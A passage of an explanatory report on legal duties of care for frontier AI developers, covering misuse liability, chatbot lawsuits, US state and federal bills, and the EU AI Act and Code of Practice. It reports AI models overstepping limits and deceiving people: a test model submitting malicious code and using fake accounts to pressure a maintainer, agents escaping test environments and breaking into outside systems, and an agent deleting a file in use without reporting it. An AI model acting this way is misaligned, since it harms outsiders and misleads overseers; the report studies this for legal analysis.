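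Some courts protect sellers from liability even when misuse is foreseeable. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences, and states disagree about when gun manufacturers should be liable for shootings. Ramakrishnan rejects the view, held by some in the AI industry, that a developer should never be liable for misuse of its model, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty. If a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack, it would be unreasonable to blame the developer. The case for liability is stronger if the developer could easily have blocked detailed help with an attack and did not.

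In a pending Florida case about misuse, a woman whose husband was killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts are reluctant to require people to warn strangers about someone else's crime, but if ChatGPT actively helped with the planning, she can argue that OpenAI's own product contributed to the harm.

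A developer might also argue that it isn't liable because the model acted unpredictably and on its own. Choi finds this much less persuasive, because releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls is itself careless. California has passed a law that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

#### Causation

If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even a victim who identifies the model must show that better precautions by the developer would have prevented the theft. The developer can argue that the criminal would have found a way around them or used a rival's model.

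Causation is easier to prove when claimants have a record of what the model did, such as a chatbot conversation that shows what the user asked and how the model answered. If no other available model could have given the same help, the developer's argument that the user could have turned to a rival also fails. Causation is therefore easiest to prove when the model has just gained a new ability, but that is also when the developer can most plausibly say that it did not foresee the harm.

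#### Evidence inside the company

The developer usually holds the most useful evidence of breach, such as test results, staff warnings and decisions about when to release a model. In American lawsuits, claimants can demand documents and question employees under oath, a process called discovery. Early dismissal can prevent discovery, so early rulings matter even when they settle little law. Discovery cannot produce the results of tests the developer never ran. The malfunction doctrine would also help, because a claimant could reach a jury without relying on internal documents.

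#### Public warnings of catastrophe

Developers have made foreseeability easier to prove by warning about their own technology. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's November 2026 filing to sell shares, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

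After such warnings, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of a biological attack or a large cyberattack. But a broad warning is little help in deciding which precaution the developer should have taken. Amodei's 25% cannot serve as P in the Hand formula, because it covers many possible disasters and cannot be used to estimate how much any one precaution would reduce the risk.

Developers may object that this punishes them for honesty, but staying silent would not help them much, because independent experts have published similar warnings. A company that warned of a danger and took sensible precautions against it would also be in a better legal position than one that only warned.

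### What the courts have decided so far

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in Florida in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies and Google, which had ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims, including negligence, to proceed. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage, and accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design.

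At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the company had been careless. The companies agreed to settle her case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence in her case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The ruling is still useful to other claimants, but it does not bind other courts.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility. At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with others against OpenAI so that the parties could share evidence and the court could resolve common legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases in all. Murphy paused the cases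 until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In consolidating the cases, the court did not decide whether these claims are true or whether OpenAI was negligent. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to be added to the consolidated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

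OpenAI also failed in April to get a federal lawsuit dismissed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the family had a similar case in state court, so this ruling did not settle the negligence question either.

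#### From one death to thousands

These cases suggest that courts will consider negligence claims over what a model says to its users. They are less useful for predicting how courts would handle mass harm, because in most of them the victim used a known model and left a record of the conversation. The victims of an engineered epidemic would probably never have used the model, and might not know who had released the virus or which model had helped. The Florida State University case is a closer comparison, because the man who died was a bystander.

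Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" amount unfair. Even without such a limit, victims could collect only what the developer and its insurers could pay.

Some recent suits do not need an injured claimant. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The four advocacy groups are suing under California's unfair competition law for a court order, not damages. If they succeed, these suits could restrain developers before a disaster, but they would not show that developers owed damages in negligence.

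### The four elements applied to a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Suppose the maintainer sued both organizations under general negligence principles.

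| Element | Claim against Anthropic | Claim against the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Likely, if it could foresee that such a test might damage outsiders' property | Likely, because it ran the test and gave the model internet access |
| Breach | Depends on what it knew about the model and what it told the testers | Depends on how it restricted and monitored the model |
| Causation | The maintainer must show that better training or warnings would have prevented the attack | Easier to prove, because the model could not have reached the project without internet access |
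| Damage | None reported | None reported |

Both claims would fail for lack of damage. The maintainer may have wasted time dealing with the fake accounts, but lost time without physical damage would normally be pure economic loss.

Breach is more debatable. Blocking submissions to real projects would presumably have taken little effort, although a test with no internet access might reveal less about how the model behaves in the real world. Anthropic could argue that it was reasonable to let a specialist government tester turn off the safeguards. The maintainer could reply that a model without safeguards needed closer supervision.

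Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine might help the maintainer reach a jury on breach. A person who did what the model did might well have committed a crime, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so the company presumably did not intend it. But misbehaviour in a test with the safeguards off is weaker evidence of carelessness than the same behaviour in a released product. In later replays, the model attacked just as often when testers told it the target was a real, unrelated person. Anyone who now ran a similar test with open internet access would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

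Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code, and it had disabled a hospital's computers and killed a patient. The patient's family would have suffered the kind of loss that negligence law covers. They would have to trace the failure to the model's code, and the defendants might blame the maintainer for accepting it. That defence would be weak, because one of the test's risks was that the model would deceive the maintainer.

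### What the EU lost with the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have given the patient's family more help by making it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and such claims still mostly depend on each country's own law.

The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. Courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's proven fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

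Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly sends a patient home and she dies. Under the directive, her family could have asked a court to order the developer to hand over the system's accuracy tests. The AI Act requires companies to keep such records, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the Act gives the authorities, not victims, access to them, so it is unclear whether the family could obtain them.

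The loss is smaller for catastrophic risks. The disclosure rule covered systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, not every general-purpose model with systemic risk. The family of someone killed in an attack that a criminal had planned with a chatbot might not have been able to use the rule. The presumption about causation also covered systems that were not high-risk, but only if the court thought the claimant would find causation excessively difficult to prove.

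A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But claimants must show that a product was defective, so the directive may not help someone injured by an unreleased or stolen model. For those claims, Europeans still depend on national fault rules, without the help that the AI Liability Directive would have given some of them.

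## What duties have lawmakers written or proposed for frontier AI developers?

Negligence law offers no remedy until a model has hurt someone, and no court has decided how much care a frontier developer owes. Legislators have tried to define the duty in statute in advance. California and New York considered strict versions before settling for milder ones.

| What the developer must do | Where the duty appears | How a developer would break it |
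|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | California SB 1047 (vetoed), US Senate talks (no published text) | By taking too few precautions |
| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act as first passed | By releasing such a model |
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | California SB 53, the RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | By publishing no plan, or not following it |
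| Have a plan that an outside body judges adequate | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | By having a plan that is too weak |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Article 55 of the EU AI Act | By not looking for the risks, or not reducing them |

A developer can satisfy one of these duties and break another. Suppose a company skips safety tests on a new model that happens to be harmless. It has not taken reasonable care, but it hasn't released a dangerous model, and if its published plan never promised tests, it has also followed its plan. Suppose a second company tests thoroughly, adds every safeguard it can think of, and still finds that an amateur could use its model to make a dangerous virus. It could argue that it took reasonable care, but a ban on unreasonably risky releases would clearly forbid it from releasing the model.

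### California's reasonable care bill

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, came closest to putting the negligence standard into an AI statute. The bill would have required a developer to "take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", meaning a disaster of a kind and size the bill listed. Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would take reasonable care. It would also have had to assess the finished model, and could not have released one that still posed an unreasonable risk.

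The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks

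Suppose a developer's protocol promised to spend eight weeks testing whether its model could help someone with biological weapons, and its rivals tested for just as long. As the launch date approached, the developer stopped after two weeks. It would do badly on following its own protocol, and probably on rigour. If every developer stopped after two weeks, the comparison with rivals would favour this one. But a judge could still find that the whole industry had done too little, as Judge Hand did with the tugs that had no radios.

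Only the state's attorney general could have enforced these duties. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety. For a developer that had spent $200 million on computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million.

Earlier drafts of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Developers objected that nobody could give such an assurance about a new technology. In August 2024 legislators replaced this requirement with a duty of reasonable care, a standard judges already knew how to apply. The change shifted the duty's focus from the model to the company's conduct, although the separate ban on risky releases stayed in the bill.

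Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Besides his point about small, specialized models, he objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of where and how people used it. He also warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", but he did not argue that reasonable care was too vague.

His objection about use is a good one against fixed requirements, such as the yearly audit the bill would have introduced, but it is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, which demands less where the danger is smaller. Also, a model that can help someone make a weapon can do so regardless of the setting its developer intended it for.

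### How New York lost its release ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to publish a safety protocol and report incidents, but only the ban on deployment limited how dangerous a model could be.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September 2025. After negotiating with the bill's sponsors, she signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and they passed the amendments in 2026. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's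 and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Supporters of the change could say that developers now face similar rules in both states. But if a developer has followed its own plan, a New York official who thinks its model is too dangerous to release can no longer use RAISE to argue that releasing it is illegal.

### Publish a plan and follow it

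SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, cybersecurity for unreleased model weights and incident response. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who raise concerns. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

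The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws differ mostly in the details.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours | Reports required |
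| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require an audit of frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A law of this kind doesn't need to define reasonable care, because each company writes its own standard. Its main weakness is that a company could protect itself by promising less. A company that promises eight weeks of testing and does six has broken the law, even though it tested for longer than a company that complied by promising one week and doing one.

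Publication limits this, since journalists, customers and rivals can see a weak plan. A published plan could also help an injured person in a negligence case. If five developers promise to test for a danger and a sixth does not, someone suing the sixth has good evidence of what a careful developer would do. Publication doesn't help if all six plans are weak. A fine of $1 million is also only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53.

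SB 53's effect will depend partly on how California implements it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

### The EU's duty to assess and mitigate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by trying to make it misbehave
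- assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, selling or using it
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

The second of these goes further than any American law in force, because a developer must reduce the risk and cannot choose its own target. But Article 55 does not say how much risk may remain. Developers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those who don't sign it must show this in another adequate way.

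These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently" up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review any fine.

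The Commission's first major use of these powers may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The companies could argue that the Act exempts research on models they have not released. If that argument succeeds, the duty to mitigate risks from "development" will cover much less than its wording suggests.

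The UK has no equivalent law. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' cooperation. The Health and Safety at Work Act might apply to some of a developer's work in Britain, because section 3 protects anyone an employer's activities put at risk. That would be an unusual use of the Act, and the Act would be unlikely to cover a model that a company trained and ran in California.

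### What Congress has considered

Congress had not enacted any duty of this kind by early December 2026, although members of both parties had proposed one.

#### The House bill

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, as in California, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

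On 23 July, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same project (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), this official would have 180 days to make rules on several subjects, including the minimum contents of a safety framework and the licensing of "independent verification organizations". These organizations would judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks, if followed, were adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, so a company could no longer comply by promising one week of tests if the verifier thought that was too short.

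#### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chairman) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a different bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week.

US Senate negotiators considered a plan that included an explicit duty of care. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to aides cited in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Under the plan, the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear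 or biological weapons.

Three days later Rozen reported how the government might check compliance. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to find evidence that a company was careless, but here the company would have to produce evidence of its care before any accident. It is less clear whether the developer would lose if the evidence were inconclusive, as an employer does under British law.

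Negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the bill's purpose more narrowly, as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he might not sign any bill.

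Republican Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). He was seeking quick approval for a smaller measure, an AI "kill switch" that the companies would control. By 29 September the main talks had stalled. Cruz said his committee could not consider a bill until after the election because the two sides had no agreement (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

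#### Cantwell and Anthropic

On 7 October Cantwell published her own framework of six principles to guide Congress and the executive branch (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). It calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Continuous testing would cover dangers that people discover only after release, which a single test beforehand would miss. On the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

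Anthropic's draft bill, which Bloomberg reported later that month, would let the government block a model only if the threat is imminent. A government that had good evidence that a model would help terrorists, but did not know of any planning to use it, might not be able to show that the disaster was imminent. It would have a better chance of meeting a test based on unreasonable risk. Legislators have reason to examine such wording closely because Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, although a company that asks for the government to have the power to block its products is not simply trying to avoid regulation.

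Revisions to the FRONTIER Act and an outline of a separate SAFE AI Act followed in November.

### Is "reasonable" too vague to obey?

Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" under the Senate plan, partly because the senators had published no text. SB 1047 was more specific, but even its four considerations would have left a developer unsure how much care was required. Suppose one company spends $2 million testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, another spends $20 million, and neither finds anything alarming. The first company could not tell from the bill whether $2 million was enough, and it might find out only when the attorney general sued.

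The usual reply is that detailed rules go out of date. If Congress had passed a law in 2023 that listed dangerous questions and required developers to check that their models refused to answer them, it would have done nothing about the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026. Developers could also have trained their models to refuse the listed questions and little else. British safety law had the same problem before 1974.

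Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". This is a good argument against putting the details in a statute, but it does not show that a duty of reasonable care is enough on its own. Under the Act, an official would also write minimum requirements and could change them without waiting for Congress.

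British employers have obeyed a similarly open duty for half a century, under threat of prosecution. But HSE publishes guidance for them, and factory owners can learn from thousands of earlier accidents with the same machines. Frontier developers have few accidents to learn from and no regulator with comparable guidance. The objection is therefore stronger for AI than it was for factories, at least until such guidance exists.

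Vagueness also does less damage if a company can find out what the law requires before facing a penalty. Under the Senate plan, the commerce secretary could ask for proof of precautions from the company that had spent $2 million, and tell it that its tests were inadequate. The company could then run more tests before releasing the model. But a vague standard gives the secretary a lot of discretion, which an administration could use to punish a company it disliked. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring published criteria and written reasons. MetLife won its case because regulators had not followed their own published guidance.

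### Should an agency or a court decide?

An agency can test a model before release and use classified information about weapons. A court is more independent of the president, hears both sides and must explain its decision, but judges are not experts in biology or computer security.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. If CAISI had too few testers, models would therefore be released before it had finished evaluating them. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a private assessment industry,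 which does not yet exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to do the assessments at first, with approved private assessors gradually taking over.

Courts may be too slow to settle disputes over blocked models, because developers release new models every few months and a lawsuit can take years. If the block stays in force during the lawsuit, the company may win the right to release a model that nobody wants any more. If the court suspends the block, the public may already be using the model by the time a judge finds it too dangerous, and if the company has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Whoever decides whether the block applies during the lawsuit will therefore often determine the outcome in practice. Reuters reported that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

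When British inspectors order a company to stop dangerous work, the order normally stays in force during an appeal. Congress could adopt the same rule for blocks on frontier AI developers, but have each block lapse after a short period, perhaps 30 days, unless a judge extended it. The government would have to gather its evidence quickly, but a company would not lose months to a mistaken decision.

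Congress would also have to say who defines "reasonable". In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but it gave "reasonable" as an example of a word that can leave an agency some flexibility. If Congress expressly told the commerce secretary to set the standard, judges would probably only enforce its outer limits, whereas they would have much more to decide if Congress merely required reasonable care.

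### Should federal law replace state law?

The talks also had to deal with preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The industry has wanted federal rules for some time. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for frontier models in 2023. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

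A developer sells the same model in every state, so training a separate one for Illinois would be impractical. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework is worth having only if it replaces state law, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. One large state can also set rules for people who have no vote there.

So far the patchwork of state laws is small. A developer could meet most requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws by publishing one thorough framework, meeting the shortest reporting deadline and paying for the Illinois audit. The case for preemption will grow stronger if other states pass conflicting laws, for example if one requires a developer to publish test results that another requires it to keep secret.

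Opponents worry about what would replace the state laws. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws about its use. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would turn the current minimum standard into a federal maximum. Trahan's office answered that the bill would write the state laws' main protections into federal law, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

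Another risk of the Senate plan is that its duty of care would depend heavily on the commerce secretary asking for proof. If a secretary never asked, developers would face little federal pressure, and states could no longer regulate the risks the bill covered. Any law that displaced state rules at once but left an agency to write the federal ones later could create a similar gap for a few months.

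Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes narrow and conditional preemption. Congress could, for instance, displace state rules only if they covered the same risks as federal rules that were already in force. The three-year limit in the June draft is another compromise. Congress would have to revisit the question while the technology was still changing, but companies would not know which rules they would face in the fourth year.

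Preemption might also affect people who sue after an accident. Courts have let federal rules replace the state duty of care for nuclear plants, but not for aircraft engines. The June draft probably would not have preempted ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development. If a bill created a federal duty of care without mentioning state claims, developers could argue that the federal duty had replaced them. Adding a sentence that preserves state claims would prevent years of litigation over whether it had.

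## What would a developer have to do to meet the duty?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The most detailed instructions so far are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

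The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act. American courts don't have to consider the code, though they could treat it, like the NIST framework, as evidence of reasonable care. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations outside Europe.

### The steps and the records

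| Step | What the code requires | What a careful developer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Assess the four named risks and look for others | A dated list of the risks it considered, with its reasons for dropping any |
| Model scenarios | Describe how each risk could lead to harm | Written scenarios that identify which steps the model would make easier |
| Set acceptance criteria | Define measurable levels of capability, including one the model has not reached | Limits it wrote down before it saw the test results |
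| Evaluate | Try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out the model's abilities | Methods, full results and random samples of the model's answers |
| Apply safeguards | Use safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks | Records of the attacks it tried, including those that worked |
| Secure the weights | Name the attackers it is defending against | A register of every copy, access logs and outside security reviews |
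| Decide on release | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Its reasons, and the conditions under which they would no longer hold |
| Monitor | Keep gathering information after release | User reports, logs and the changes it made in response |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days | A timeline of what staff knew and when |
| Assign responsibility | Give a senior manager who does not run research or products the job of monitoring risk | Names, budgets and the minutes of a board committee |
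| Allow outside review | Have independent evaluators test the model, with a few exceptions | Their reports, and how much time and access they had |

The code requires "state of the art" methods for most of the technical work, which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. On Choi's account, ordinary negligence law is more lenient because it does not require developers to adopt research that practitioners have not yet accepted. The code also considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, whereas SB 1047 gave no figure.

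The safety margin matters most when a result is close to the limit. Suppose a developer decides not to release a model if more than 20% of amateurs could complete a dangerous laboratory task with its help. The developer tests 50 amateurs and 8 succeed, which is 16%. With so few people tested, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 30%. A developer that took the margin seriously would add safeguards or test more people before releasing the model.

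But the developer also chose the 20%. British regulators suggested a limit for intolerable accidents, whereas the code lets each company set its own limit and justify it to the Commission's AI Office. A company may even express its estimate of a risk as a word, such as "moderate", rather than a number.

The code is more specific about the theft of model weights. A developer must at least protect them against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models, since a model might copy its own weights.

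The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors badly can report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a developer can miss break-ins by its own models. In July Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which its models broke into outsiders' systems during tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. A record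 of the second search would help a developer show in court that it had taken care, but the seven months it took to notice the January break-in would help the plaintiff.

### What has become custom

Developers of the leading models now commonly publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a system card that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A large developer that published neither would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful, and it would be breaking the law in California.

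Developers have also converged on the main subjects of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Anthropic tests for similar dangers. OpenAI's tracked categories do not include harmful manipulation, which the code requires signatories to assess, but OpenAI could still assess it in the separate report it owes the AI Office.

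Companies have agreed much less on what result should stop a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted most of Anthropic's decisions about Claude Mythos 5.2 but called such judgments "a function of vibes". In one exercise, teams used the model to plan scientific work. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with an earlier model, but they rated none of the plans above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision.

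Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a different threshold, for risks from automating AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Anthropic had updated this threshold in August. Revising a limit can be sensible when the science changes, but a company that revises one as its models approach it should expect a court to ask why. The code requires companies to record each change to their framework and the reason for it.

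#### What independent tests found

Most public information about the safety of models comes from their developers, but some comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method of doing so had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

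In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to free up storage space that deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

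According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ almost as much within one company as between companies.

These results vary too widely to establish a customary rate of cheating. The best scores could still help a claimant, because they show what was achievable in late 2026, much as cheap radios did in the case of the two tugs. A developer whose agent cheated half the time would have to explain why it had not done better. It could answer that deleting a file is far less serious than a catastrophe, and that a cheaper or older model need not match the best one. A low rate does not guarantee safety either, because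 an agent that cheats in 0.8% of a million tasks cheats 8,000 times.

The tracker also measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. A careful developer would therefore not rely only on the model to refuse, but would also look for users who keep trying and ban them.

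### What an AI safety case would contain

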